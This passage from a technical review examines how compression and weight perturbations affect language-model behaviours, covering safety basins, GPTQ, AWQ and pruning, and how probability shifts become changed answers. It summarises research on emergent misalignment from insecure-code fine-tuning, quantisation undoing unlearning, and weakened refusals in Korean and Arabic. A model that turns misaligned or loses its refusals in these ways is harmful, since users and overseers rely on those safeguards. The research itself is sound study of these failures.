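Researchers can test whether behaviours have their own landscapes by moving the weights and measuring each behaviour separately. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng et al., 2024) did this for safety in four open models, moving the weights along random directions, and introduced the term "safety basin" for the region in which a model stays safe. *AsFT* (2025), a paper on safer fine-tuning, defines the basin as the set of moves along two random directions, up to a maximum distance in each, that keep a measure of harm below a threshold. That measure is usually the share of attacks that succeed.

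Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, extended the method to several capabilities of the same model. They added random noise to the weights of Llama, Qwen and Mistral chat models with 7 to 8 billion weights, then scored the models on MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval (a programming test) and AdvBench (a set of harmful requests, used to test safety).

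Scores stayed almost constant until the noise reached a certain level, and then collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B kept a perfect safety score when noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 was added to each weight, and its MMLU and GSM8K scores did not change with noise of up to 0.0015. Its programming score fell from 0.88 without noise to 0.86 at 0.002, 0.74 at 0.004, 0.45 at 0.005 and zero at 0.006.

These amounts are close to those that rounding produces. In a group of weights whose largest is 0.05, plain rounding gives errors with a standard deviation of about 0.002 at 4 bits and 0.005 at 3 bits. The comparison is rough, because rounding errors do not follow a bell curve and methods such as GPTQ shape them. But it suggests that 4-bit rounding keeps the model near the edge of the programming basin and 3-bit rounding can move it outside.

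Which score falls first depends on the model. In Llama and Qwen, the safety basin was about as wide as the MMLU basin, and the programming basin was narrower. In the Mistral model, the safety basin was much narrower than the MMLU basin, so some amounts of noise would damage safety and leave MMLU intact. Larger Qwen2.5 models had wider basins. The basins of the 32-billion-weight model were nearly twice as wide as those of the 7-billion-weight model, and the half-billion-weight model had hardly any plateau.

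The scoring explains most of the apparent conflict between these plateaus and the first-order argument, under which a behaviour starts to change with the smallest error. Each answer counts as either right or wrong, so a score can stay constant while the underlying log-odds are already falling. When Chen and colleagues scored Qwen2.5-7B by likelihood instead, the plateau became a smooth curve. In addition, AdvBench consists of blatant requests, which models tend to refuse by a wide margin. A test built from borderline requests might well have a narrower basin.

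Chen and colleagues argue that the plateaus are not just an effect of scoring. Within a basin, the final result stayed correct, but the wording of an answer often changed even under greedy decoding, so the most probable token must have changed at some steps. By the definitions used here, such a model has kept its function but lost some fidelity.

#### Directions that damage safety alone

The width of a basin also depends on the direction of the move. Chen and colleagues searched for the most harmful direction, keeping the moves the same length as the random ones. All four scores collapsed at the smallest step they tested in that direction. Compression does not search for such a direction, so this result mainly shows that a wide basin does not protect against every possible change.

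Another of their tests bears more directly on selective damage. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model to write code with hidden security holes makes it misbehave on unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Chen and colleagues computed the gradient of Qwen2.5-7B on this insecure code and on secure code for the same tasks, then moved the weights along each gradient. The MMLU basin was similarly wide in both directions, but the AdvBench basin was much narrower in the insecure direction.

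So some changes to the weights damage safety well before they damage general knowledge, as expected from the derivation. But the direction of these changes comes from training on a particular dataset, and there is no known reason for rounding errors to follow it. Only tests on compressed checkpoints can establish how often compression causes such selective damage.

Chen and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage. Take the average score of a model after adding noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to its weights. If something then moves the original weights by $d$, this average falls by at most

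$$\frac{\lVert d \rVert}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}$$

for any test scored between 0 and 1. The theorem holds for every kind of change, including compression, but it is far too loose to be useful there. With $\sigma = 0.003$, the limit reaches 1, and so excludes nothing, once the weights have moved 0.0075 in total. Rounding 7 billion weights with a typical error of 0.002 each moves them about 167. For compression, a wide basin is therefore an observation about most random directions and gives no guarantee.

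### Curvature measured for particular behaviours

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, study why fine-tuning on harmless data weakens safety. They describe each skill, such as refusing harmful requests, by the log-probability the model gives to ideal answers on a set of prompts for that skill. If the weights move by $d$, this quantity, $u_i$ for skill $i$, falls by about

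$$\Delta u_i \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top F_i\, d$$

$F_i$ is the skill's Fisher information matrix, an average of products of log-probability gradients used in place of the Hessian. Its leading eigenvectors are the directions in which a small change to the weights damages the skill most, and they span the skill's "sensitivity subspace". Each skill has its own prompts and therefore its own matrix and subspace.

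This formula has no first-order term because Springer and colleagues assume that the original model already gives the ideal distribution of answers for every skill. A weaker assumption in their appendix also rules out a first-order term, since it requires moves in opposite directions to both be harmful. Real models probably fall short of the ideal distribution, but even in a model that reaches it, the refusal rate can change at first order. In the worked example, the model matched its corpus exactly, so the log-probability had no slope, but the log-odds did. For a model with the ideal distribution, the first-order effect on the refusal rate disappears only when the model always or never refuses.

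Springer and colleagues estimated $F_i$ for safety by taking gradients on 100 safe answers and projecting them into a smaller space. The eigenvalues fell steeply, which they interpret as evidence that safety depends on few directions. Some of this drop is inevitable, because if each answer contributes one gradient, the matrix has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, however many directions matter in the full model. A larger sample would make the result more convincing.

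If safety depends on few directions, random errors should do it little harm. A random move in a space of $n$ weights has only about $k/n$ of its squared length inside a subspace of $k$ dimensions. Springer and colleagues prove this result but say it does not describe fine-tuning, because training updates are far from random. It seems to describe plain rounding better. It may not describe pruning, which removes specific weights. Springer and colleagues cite earlier work by Wei and colleagues, in which modifying a specific 3% of the weights broke safety while modifying a random 3% had almost no effect.

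Their main theorem concerns how gradient descent bends towards a sensitivity subspace during training, so it does not carry over to rounding, which changes the weights without following the gradient of a new task. Their practical measure, the "overlap score", carries over more easily. It computes $d^\top F_i\, d$, where $d$ is the actual weight change, and a rounding error can be used as $d$.

In tests on two small models with seven fine-tuning datasets, the score mostly separated harmful from harmless data when all the weights were trained, but not when LoRA was used, which trains small added matrices. It also failed to single out one selected set of 100 ordinary instructions, even though fine-tuning on them raised a Llama model's harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.70 on a scale of 1 to 5. A low score would therefore be poor evidence that a compressed checkpoint is safe.

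#### A persona with its own curvature and slope

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, measured both curvature and slope for one behaviour in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, acting as a reckless adviser rather than a careful one. To measure curvature, Nadaf took eight directions in the weights from three published versions of the model that others had fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice. The total curvature of a loss for the behaviour was 6.92 times as large along these directions as along eight matched random ones. Most of that curvature lay in about half as many directions as it did in the random set.

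The loss rose at least quadratically in every direction tested. This rules out one possible explanation of emergent misalignment, that the persona shifts easily because the loss is flat along it. It also means that a compression error of a given size can raise the loss more along persona directions than along random ones. But the model has 14 billion weights, so a random error would have only a small component along these eight directions.

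The slope comes from a separate test, in which Nadaf computed the gradient of a margin at the original weights. The margin is the log-probability of misaligned answers minus that of aligned answers to the same questions. The first fine-tuning step on insecure code had a cosine of about 0.02 with the gradient. The cosine was slightly higher for ordinary chat data and about 0.000003 for a random direction. The margin thus has a slope before any fine-tuning begins, as the first-order argument requires.

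Across groups of prompts, the slope at the first step also correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with how far the margin later moved, over up to 375 steps of training. Nadaf attributes most of this correlation to some prompts being easier to move than others, whatever the training data.

The size of rounding's effect on such a margin is hard to predict. Per unit of distance, a random error moves the weights along the gradient thousands of times less than a training step does. But rounding moves the weights further overall. The estimate above was 167 for a model with 7 billion weights, while Chen and colleagues measured a distance of about 3 for Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. Computing $h^\top d$ for an actual rounding error would answer the question directly and requires only one gradient.

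A shift in the margin may not show up in what the model writes. The original model gave no misaligned answers in 400 attempts. After fine-tuning on insecure code, between 1.8% and 5.2% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on the same code presented as teaching material produced 4.5% to 8.0% misaligned answers, although the first step had raised the margin less. At least in this model, small differences in log-probability are therefore a poor predictor of small differences in judged behaviour.

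### The same loss from different mechanisms

Two models can also have equally low loss while solving the same task in different ways. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) studies this in image classifiers. It calls two models mechanistically similar if their predictions withstand the same changes to the input. For example, a classifier that recognises boats by their shape and one that relies on the water behind them may do equally well on ordinary photographs, but only the first should still recognise a boat against a new background.

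To control what the models learned, Lubana and colleagues added a small box to many of the training pictures, whose position indicated the correct label. The classifiers came to rely on the box. The researchers then tried to remove this reliance by training them further on 2,500 pictures without boxes, using either ordinary fine-tuning or their own method, which pushes the weights into a different region of the loss landscape. The table gives accuracy for classifiers first trained on data with boxes in 60% of the pictures.

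| Test pictures | Ordinary fine-tuning | Their method |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in the correct position | 98.4% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random position | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Correct box, unrelated picture | 83.4% | 8.8% |

The two classifiers would score nearly the same on a benchmark of clean pictures, even though one still classifies by the box, almost regardless of the rest of the picture, and the other ignores the box.

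Two trained models are mode-connected if they are joined by a path along which the loss never rises above the linear interpolation between its values at the two ends. Lubana and colleagues prove that, in a large enough network, such a path exists even between models with different mechanisms, so a barrier of high loss need not separate them. In their experiments, they found simple curved paths of this kind between such models, but no straight ones.

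They conjecture from this that if no straight low-loss path connects two models, the models must use different mechanisms. But such a path can also connect models with different mechanisms, as they show for simple linear models.

This limits what we can learn by applying the test to compression. If the quadratic formula holds, moving a fraction $t$ of the way from the original weights to the compressed ones raises the loss by $t^2$ times the total increase, which is below the straight line at $t$ times that increase. A lightly compressed checkpoint therefore passes whatever has happened to its behaviours. A failure would be informative, but should occur only when the compression is too coarse for the formula to hold.

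Their way of comparing models transfers better, although they used image classifiers with artificial cues and no compression. They change one feature of the input and check whether both models respond alike. To test refusal this way, one could give the original model and the compressed checkpoint pairs of requests that share their wording but differ in whether the request is harmful. If the original refuses only the harmful request in each pair and the checkpoint refuses both or neither, the checkpoint has stopped using harmfulness to decide what to refuse, even if its perplexity is unchanged.

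## What rounding and calibration data protect

Each compression method minimises a particular quantity, so the errors left in a model's weights depend on the method. In the common methods, that quantity has no term for refusal, stereotypes or any other behaviour. These methods protect a behaviour only to the extent that it relies on the same weights and inputs as the calibration text.

### What each method minimises

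Plain rounding minimises the distance each weight moves. It uses no calibration data, so it favours no behaviour over another, but it does a lot of damage at low precision. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) compared it with the paper's own method, also called GPTQ, on OPT-175B, an open model with 175 billion weights. At 4 bits, plain rounding raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 8.34 to 10.54, while GPTQ raised it only to 8.37. At 3 bits, plain rounding raised it to about 7,300 and GPTQ to 8.68.

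GPTQ does better because it tries to preserve each layer's output, not the weights themselves. Let $W$ be a layer's original weights, $\hat W$ the rounded ones and $x_t$ the layer's input at calibration token $t$. GPTQ looks for the $\hat W$ that minimises

$$\sum_t \lVert W x_t - \hat W x_t \rVert^2$$

This error is exactly quadratic in the weights. Each row of $W$ has the same Hessian, $H = 2\sum_t x_t x_t^\top$, which depends only on the layer's inputs. Unlike the Hessian of the model's loss, it contains no information about the model's final answer.

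GPTQ uses this Hessian to compensate for each error. After rounding a weight $w_q$ to $\hat w_q$, it changes the weights it has not yet rounded by

$$\delta = -\frac{w_q - \hat w_q}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}\,(H^{-1})_{:,q}$$

where the last factor is column $q$ of the inverse Hessian. The formula comes from Optimal Brain Surgeon, a pruning method from 1993 that extended Optimal Brain Damage by including interactions between weights. An earlier adaptation to rounding always picked the weight with the smallest error next. Frantar and colleagues found that a fixed order works almost as well. All rows can then share one inverse Hessian, which brings the time for OPT-175B down to about four hours on one graphics processor.

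*SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) applies the same objective and correction to pruning. Removing weight $w_m$ increases the objective by $w_m^2/[H^{-1}]_{mm}$, and SparseGPT removes the weights with the smallest increase. It could remove 50 to 60% of OPT-175B's weights with little loss of accuracy. With magnitude pruning, accuracy held only until 10% of the weights were removed and collapsed beyond 30%.

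Wanda is simpler. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, give each weight the score

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

where $\lVert X_j \rVert_2$ is the size of input $j$ over all calibration tokens. Wanda ranks the weights separately for each output of a layer and does not correct the survivors. Sun and colleagues show that SparseGPT's cost reduces to the square of this score if one ignores interactions between inputs. With half the weights removed, the average accuracy of LLaMA-7B on seven tasks fell from 60.0% to 54.2% with Wanda, 54.9% with SparseGPT and 46.9% with magnitude pruning. Most of the benefit therefore comes from taking the size of the inputs into account.

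AWQ relies on the same fact for rounding. In *AWQ*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) rounded OPT-6.7B to 3 bits but kept 1% of its input channels at 16 bits. Keeping the channels with the largest activations lowered perplexity from 23.5 to 11.4, close to the original model's 10.9, while keeping those with the largest weights lowered it only to 22.4.

Mixing precisions this way is awkward for hardware, so AWQ multiplies the weights of an important channel by a factor $s$ before rounding and divides the channel's input by $s$. If the rounding step stays the same, the error on that channel shrinks by a factor of $s$. Doubling the weights in the top 1% of channels gave a perplexity of 11.9, but multiplying them by four gave 12.4 because the enlarged weights widened the rounding step for neighbouring weights. The full method sets each channel's factor from its average activation and uses the calibration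 data to choose how strongly to scale.

### Errors on inputs outside the sample

An example shows what can happen to prompts that are missing from the calibration data. Suppose the rounding step is 0.1 and an output depends on two inputs, with weights 0.14 and 0.34. The inputs are always equal in the calibration data, but another kind of prompt, absent from the data, makes them opposite.

| | Weights | Output, inputs 1, 1 | Output, inputs 1, −1 |
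|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.14, 0.34 | 0.48 | −0.20 |
| Plain rounding | 0.1, 0.3 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| GPTQ | 0.1, 0.4 | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| Wanda, half pruned | 0, 0.34 | 0.34 | −0.34 |
| SparseGPT, half pruned | 0, 0.48 | 0.48 | −0.48 |

GPTQ rounds 0.14 down to 0.1 and adds the missing 0.04 to the other weight, which becomes 0.38 and rounds to 0.4. This reduces the error on the calibration input to 0.02, from 0.08 with plain rounding. But on the opposite inputs, where plain rounding happens to be exact, GPTQ is off by 0.10. The trade-off is stronger with SparseGPT, which reproduces the calibration output almost perfectly but more than doubles the size of the output on the opposite inputs. AWQ would give the same result as plain rounding here, because both inputs are equally large.

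The trade-off doesn't depend on the convenient weights in this example. If rounding errors are independent and evenly spread, GPTQ's correction halves the average squared error when the inputs are equal and multiplies it by 2.5 when they are opposite.

A prompt that is absent from the calibration data adds no term to GPTQ's sum, so any protection it gets comes from layer inputs that overlap with those of the calibration text. There is usually some overlap. Frantar and colleagues used 128 segments of 2,048 tokens from C4, a collection of web pages. This gives 262,144 tokens, or 64 for every input of a layer with 4,096 inputs, so few input directions are likely to be missing entirely. For numerical stability, GPTQ also adds 1% of the Hessian's average diagonal value to each diagonal entry, which slightly penalises errors in every direction.

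The overlap may be smaller for chat models. Web pages do not contain the special markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply, and a refusal normally begins right after such a marker. The model's internal inputs at that position could be quite different from those on web text.

Adding harmful requests to the sample would help GPTQ and SparseGPT reproduce each layer's outputs on those prompts more accurately, but neither method would single out the errors that change whether the model refuses. GPTQ's sum counts all errors in a layer's output equally. The gradient $h$ from the previous section would identify the ones that affect refusal, but GPTQ never computes it. Frantar and Alistarh describe SparseGPT as "entirely local" because it also works layer by layer, without gradients from the whole model.

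### How much the choice of text matters

Frantar and colleagues present calibrating GPTQ on random web text as an advantage, because the method uses no data from the tasks used to test it. Their results show that a correction based on this text can also help on ordinary English prose from other sources. On newspaper articles, the original OPT-175B had a perplexity of 12.01. The 4-bit GPTQ version reached 12.26, while plain rounding gave 14.22.

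Lin and colleagues tested a larger mismatch. They rounded OPT-6.7B to 3 bits using either medical abstracts from PubMed or emails from Enron as calibration data, then measured perplexity on separate samples of both.

| Calibration data | Test text | GPTQ | AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | PubMed | 32.48 | 32.56 |
| Enron | PubMed | 34.81 | 33.16 |
| Enron | Enron | 45.52 | 44.57 |
| PubMed | Enron | 50.41 | 45.07 |

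Calibrating on text that didn't match the test text raised GPTQ's perplexity by 7% and 11%, but AWQ's by less than 2%. This is consistent with how the methods work, since AWQ uses little from the sample beyond the average size of each activation, while GPTQ fits its corrections to the way inputs vary together. On PubMed, GPTQ is slightly better than AWQ when both are calibrated on matching data, but clearly worse when both are calibrated on emails. However, AWQ's own developers ran this test, and they used one older model at 3 bits. The two sources are also unusually narrow, so a mixed web sample should cause smaller problems.

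Results on specialised tasks are less consistent. CodeLlama-7B-Instruct originally solved 38.5% of a set of programming problems. After Lin and colleagues rounded it to 4 bits, it solved 37.5% with plain rounding, 32.0% with GPTQ and 40.6% with AWQ. GPTQ did worse than plain rounding, which uses no data, as the example above would suggest for unfamiliar inputs. But GPTQ did better than plain rounding on school mathematics, where Llama-2-13B scored 26.2% originally, 21.2% after plain rounding and 24.3% after GPTQ. For pruning, von Rad and colleagues report that calibration on task-specific data can improve reasoning.

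*ConceptPrune* (2024) uses Wanda's score to remove a function instead of keeping one. It eliminates a chosen concept from an image generator by pruning the highest-scoring weights in each row, whereas Wanda prunes the lowest.

#### Evidence from behaviours

All of these tests measure capability. The most relevant safety comparison is in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026), which tested compressed models on harmful questions in English, Korean and Arabic. Each compression method used its recommended calibration data, which for GPTQ is C4, a collection of English web pages. After 4-bit GPTQ, the share of safe answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct barely changed in English, but fell from 81.3% to 74.5% in Korean and from 81.4% to 72.3% in Arabic. AWQ lowered the share by 1.1 points in Korean and 3.8 in Arabic.

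This is what one would expect if English calibration text failed to protect behaviour in other languages, and if GPTQ depended on that text more than AWQ does. But refusals in Korean and Arabic may also have been less secure to begin with, so that an error of the same size would do more damage there. The results for LLM.int8() give some support to this second explanation, because the method needs no calibration data and still lowered the share of safe answers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 0.2 points in English, 1.9 in Korean and 3.6 in Arabic. Running GPTQ on the same model at the same number of bits, once with English and once with multilingual calibration data, would be the most direct way to separate the two explanations.

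Llama's GPTQ results are harder to interpret because something more general may have gone wrong with the checkpoint. Safe answers fell from 15.2% to 6.9% in Korean and from 31.9% to 15.3% in Arabic, but accuracy on an English multiple-choice safety test also fell, from 76.5% to 34.7%.

For stereotypes, Ferrara argues explicitly that quantisers use calibration data on coding and chat to choose which weights to store more precisely, so they do not specifically protect the weights that restrain bias. Ferrara describes this account as "mechanistic, not a proof", and the study's own results leave some doubt about it. According to an independent judge, the rate of stereotypes in open-ended answers was 26.7% at 2 bits and 26.6% at 1 bit, but the 1-bit build stores its main components at one uniform precision, so that choice of weights cannot explain its rate. Ferrara also argues that models avoid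 stereotypes in open-ended answers by a narrower margin than they refuse harmful requests. If so, even plain rounding would affect stereotypes more than refusals, and the calibration data might add little.

The calibration explanation is therefore plausible for behaviours and has reasonable support for perplexity. Frantar and colleagues called for a thorough study of how compression affects bias because they had measured only accuracy and perplexity.

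### Behaviours added by small updates

Developers often add behaviours late, through fine-tuning that changes each weight only slightly. When these changes are smaller than the rounding step, most weights round to the same value as before, so rounding might seem to erase the update.

A simple calculation suggests that rounding can preserve the average size of a fine-tuning update even when the update is much smaller than the rounding step. Suppose fine-tuning moves every weight by $u = 0.0005$, up or down, and the rounding step is $S = 0.01$. Assume also that the original weights are spread evenly between the thresholds where rounding switches from one value to the next. A weight then crosses a threshold with probability $u/S$, or 5%. The other 95% of weights round to the same values as before, but each weight that crosses changes by the full 0.01. The average size of the change is therefore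 $0.05 \times 0.01 = 0.0005$, the same as the original update.

The average survives, but with a lot of noise. The noise on each weight has standard deviation

$$\sqrt{u(S-u)} \approx 0.0022$$

so over the whole model the noise is about 4.4 times as long as the update. That sounds overwhelming, but the noise points in a random direction. In a model with 7 billion weights, the update has a length of about 42. If its cosine with the gradient of a behaviour is 0.02, roughly what Nadaf measured for a first training step on insecure code, it moves the weights by 0.84 along that gradient. The noise moves them by only about 0.002 in the same direction.

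Real updates can be even smaller. Chen and colleagues reported a distance of about 3 for a Qwen model fine-tuned on ordinary instructions, which is roughly 0.00004 per weight. With the same rounding step, about 0.4% of the weights would round to a different value, and the noise would be 17 times as long as the update. At a cosine of 0.02, the update's effect along the gradient would still be about a hundred times that of the noise.

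However, the assumption of evenly spread weights is essential. If the original weights already sit on the rounding grid, as they do in a model released at 4 bits, each weight is in the middle of its cell and has to move 0.005 to reach a new value. If someone fine-tunes such a model at higher precision and then rounds it back onto the same grid, an update of 0.0005 disappears.

#### Unlearned knowledge and one-bit updates

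Published results are mixed on whether small updates survive rounding. Unlearning is extra training that makes a model forget selected text, such as copyrighted books, ideally without harming its other abilities. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2024) found that rounding can undo it. With unlearning methods designed to preserve general performance, models retained an average of 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantisation.

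Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the updates, which leaves most weights with the same rounded values as in the original model. By the calculation above, most weights do round to the same values, but the few that jump should preserve the average effect of the update, so something else probably contributes. One possibility is curvature, which the first-order calculation leaves out. In the 7-billion-weight example, rounding moves the fine-tuned weights by about 240 in total, nearly six times the length of the update. If forgetting works only in a narrow region around the weights that unlearning found, a random move of that length could leave the region, even though very little of the move lies along any one gradient.

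*BitDelta* (Liu et al., 2024) found that fine-tuning updates can still work when stored very coarsely. The method subtracts a base model's weights from those of its fine-tuned version and stores only the sign of each difference, plus one scale for each weight matrix. Llama-2 and Mistral models of up to 70 billion weights performed almost as well with these one-bit updates as with the full ones.

The two findings are compatible, because *BitDelta* keeps the base model at high precision and uses a rounding step that matches the size of the update. If the changes to the weights follow a bell curve, storing their signs adds an error about 0.6 times as long as the update, while the noise in the calculation above was 4.4 times as long. *BitDelta* therefore shows that a behaviour added by fine-tuning doesn't depend on the exact size of each change, but not that the behaviour survives rounding the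 finished model to 4 bits.

### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to change the calibration data. If one token in 1,000 comes from harmful requests and the replies to them, errors on those tokens make up about a thousandth of GPTQ's sum, assuming inputs are of similar size. Replacing 13 of the 128 segments with such conversations would raise their share to about a tenth. The file would be no larger, although ordinary text would count slightly less. In Lin and colleagues' test, switching to matching data lowered GPTQ's perplexity by 7% and 10%. It is uncertain whether refusal would benefit as much, because the objective would still count all output errors equally. The same switch changed AWQ's perplexity by less than 2%, so a new sample seems less likely to help AWQ.

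#### Keeping critical weights at 16 bits

A more targeted approach keeps the weights that matter most for a behaviour at their original precision. In the previous section's approximation, independent rounding errors with standard deviation $s$ shift the log-odds of refusal by a random amount with variance $s^2\sum_i h_i^2$. Leaving weight $i$ unrounded removes its term from the sum, so protecting the weights with the largest squared gradients reduces the variance most.

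Al Hakim and colleagues use squared gradients in much this way. For each weight, they compute one squared gradient for safety, using AdvBench, and another for fairness, using StereoSet, a set of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences. They subtract the corresponding value for general text from each, so the ranking favours weights that matter more for the behaviour than for general performance. Each measurement uses 128 examples. In their main experiment, they kept the top 60% of weights at 16 bits and rounded the rest to 4 bits with AWQ.

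The table shows the percentage of answers to harmful requests that were safe. The bits per weight follow from the proportions above and exclude scales and other overhead.

| | Original | AWQ | Protected | LLM.int8() |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per weight | 16 | 4 | 11.2 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, English | 83.3 | 80.6 | 90.3 | 83.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Korean | 15.2 | 9.6 | 66.1 | 13.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Arabic | 31.9 | 24.7 | 89.1 | 28.3 |
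| Qwen2.5-7B, Korean | 81.3 | 80.2 | 90.1 | 81.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Arabic | 81.4 | 77.6 | 89.1 | 81.8 |
| Gemma-7B, Korean | 50.9 | 45.3 | 54.5 | 49.8 |
| Gemma-7B, Arabic | 57.1 | 56.0 | 62.4 | 58.8 |

Protection more than reversed the decline from AWQ in every row. For Llama in Korean, the share of safe answers rose to more than four times the original model's. That may be welcome, but it is a new behaviour rather than a preserved one. It is also hard to explain, because keeping weights at their original values should bring a checkpoint closer to the original model. A model that had become more reluctant to answer anything in Korean and Arabic would produce the same numbers, so the result needs a matching test with harmless requests in those languages. On AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary English instructions, the protected models did about as well as the originals, which is evidence against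 a general refusal to answer, at least in English.

LLM.int8() reproduced the original model's behaviour more closely than the protected models did, and with fewer bits. Its results are within 3.6 points of the original's throughout the table, while the protected models' results differ by up to 57 points.

The method also worked with fewer protected weights. With 20% of Llama's weights at 16 bits and the rest at 4, an average of 6.4 bits per weight, the model gave harmful answers to 4.8% of the requests in Do-Not-Answer, an English safety test, compared with 6.1% for the original. Its accuracy on the multiple-choice safety test was 2.7 points lower than the original's. The file must also record which weights are protected, which takes up to one more bit per weight. Scattering 16-bit values among 4-bit ones also creates the same hardware problem that led Lin and colleagues to use scaling.

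The best way to choose the weights isn't yet clear. Al Hakim and colleagues compared their ranking with one from an earlier method, again keeping 20% of the weights. Their ranking produced fewer harmful answers on one test, 6.7% against 9.3%, but more on Do-Not-Answer, 4.8% against 3.4%. Their fairness results on StereoSet should also be read with some caution, because they chose the weights using one part of that dataset and tested the model on another.

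#### Training the compressed model to match

The remaining option is to train the compressed model to imitate the original. Ordinary retraining after pruning rewards correct answers, so it can restore accuracy without restoring the original's decisions. *Going Beyond Classification Accuracy Metrics in Model Compression* (Joseph, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2020) instead tests a loss that penalises the squared difference between the logits of the original and compressed image classifiers. Logits are the scores a classifier computes for each class before turning them into probabilities.

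The largest improvement was for ResNet-20, a small network, on CIFAR-100, which has 10,000 test pictures in 100 classes. With a standard pruning method, the compressed network was only 1.9 points less accurate than the original, but it classified 1,903 pictures differently. With the matching loss, that number fell to 465. Among pictures the original classified correctly, the number of changes fell from 639 to 113. Accuracy also returned to the original's level.

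The gains were smaller for other networks. For a deeper network on the same data, the number of changed predictions fell from 1,925 to 1,092. In one case, the matching loss alone reduced the changes by only a tenth, from 550 to 496, while combining it with the usual loss for correct labels reduced them to 301.

The baseline already included some imitation of the original, so the comparison isn't simply between matching and no matching. Still, these results are for small image classifiers, and language models have far more possible outputs. For a language model, the corresponding loss would compare next-token probabilities, so developers would have to run the original model on all the training text as well as update the compressed one. The training text would also have to include the prompts of interest, because a compressed model that learns to match the original on web pages alone could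 still answer a harmful request differently. Developers who control the original training can also use SAM to make the model less sensitive to rounding before compression, although the results for SAM so far concern general performance.

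## How shifted probabilities become changed answers

When compression shifts a model's next-token probabilities, the most probable token usually stays the same, and when it does change, the answer often doesn't. The number of changed answers therefore depends on both the size of the shift and how close in probability the original model's top tokens were.

### Measuring the shift at one token

Let $p(v)$ be the probability that the original model gives to token $v$, and $q(v)$ the probability from the compressed checkpoint. The KL divergence and the total variation between them are

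$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_v p(v)\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v |p(v)-q(v)|$$

Total variation is the share of probability that must move to turn $p$ into $q$. A token flips if the two models have different favourites:

$$\arg\max_v p(v) \ne \arg\max_v q(v)$$

Evaluators average all three over the positions in a text, so the token flip rate is the share of positions with a different favourite.

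The table shows two predictions among three possible tokens, one where the original model is nearly undecided and one where it is confident.

| | A | B | C | TV | KL (nats) | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided, original | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 | | | |
| Undecided, small shift | 0.415 | 0.385 | 0.20 | 0.035 | 0.003 | no |
| Undecided, larger shift | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.012 | yes |
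| Confident, original | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | | | |
| Confident, larger shift | 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.029 | no |

The larger shift moves 0.07 of the probability from A to B in both cases. In the confident case, KL divergence is more than twice as high because B's probability more than doubles, but A is still the more likely answer.

### Why flips follow the square root of KL

In the undecided case, the larger shift is twice the smaller one, which doubles total variation and quadruples KL. The gap between the log-probabilities of A and B starts at 0.25 nats. The smaller shift moves it by 0.18 nats and the larger by 0.35, so the change in the gap is also proportional to the shift.

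This holds for small shifts in general. Suppose compression changes each token's logit, or raw score, by a small amount $\Delta z$. If $g$ is the gap between the two leading tokens, then

$$\Delta g = \Delta z_1 - \Delta z_2 \qquad\qquad \mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_p(\Delta z)$$

KL has no first-order term because it is at its minimum, zero, when nothing has changed. As described two sections ago, the average loss also lacks a first-order term, while the log-odds of refusal have one.

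A token flips when the shift against it is larger than its gap. Suppose 1% of the positions in a text have a gap below 0.1 nats, 2% have a gap below 0.2 nats, and so on. If compression changes the gaps by 0.2 nats on average and widens half of them, about 1% of the tokens flip. Quadrupling KL doubles the average change, so about 2% of the tokens flip. The flip rate is therefore roughly $\kappa\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, where $\kappa$ depends on the model and the text.

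### How well total variation predicts token flips

In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Almeida Felicio (2026) tested this relation on 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion weights. The study altered them in nine ways: plain rounding, GPTQ, AWQ, magnitude pruning, Wanda, SparseGPT, layer removal, random noise, and rounding of the key-value cache, where a model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens. This gave 802 configurations across five collections of text, including school mathematics, exam questions and Wikipedia articles. The original and altered models predicted each next token of the same fixed text (teacher forcing), so one flip could not affect later predictions.

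The ratio of flip rate to total variation had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the configurations. A total variation of 0.04 therefore means that about 4% of the tokens flip.

The square-root law also held when the model and the text stayed the same. Flips grew as KL raised to a power that averaged between 0.48 and 0.53, depending on the text. The nine kinds of change followed nearly the same curve, with average deviations of at most 5.5%, so at equal KL pruning flips about as many tokens as rounding. The law held up to a KL of about 0.25 nats, which covers plain rounding to 5 bits and most of the models rounded to 4 bits. At 2 bits, 94% to 100% of the tokens flipped.

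#### Why the same KL means different things on different texts

The conversion factor $\kappa$ ranged from 0.13 to 0.57 across models and texts. A KL of 0.01 nats could therefore correspond to anywhere from 1.3% to 5.7% of tokens flipping.

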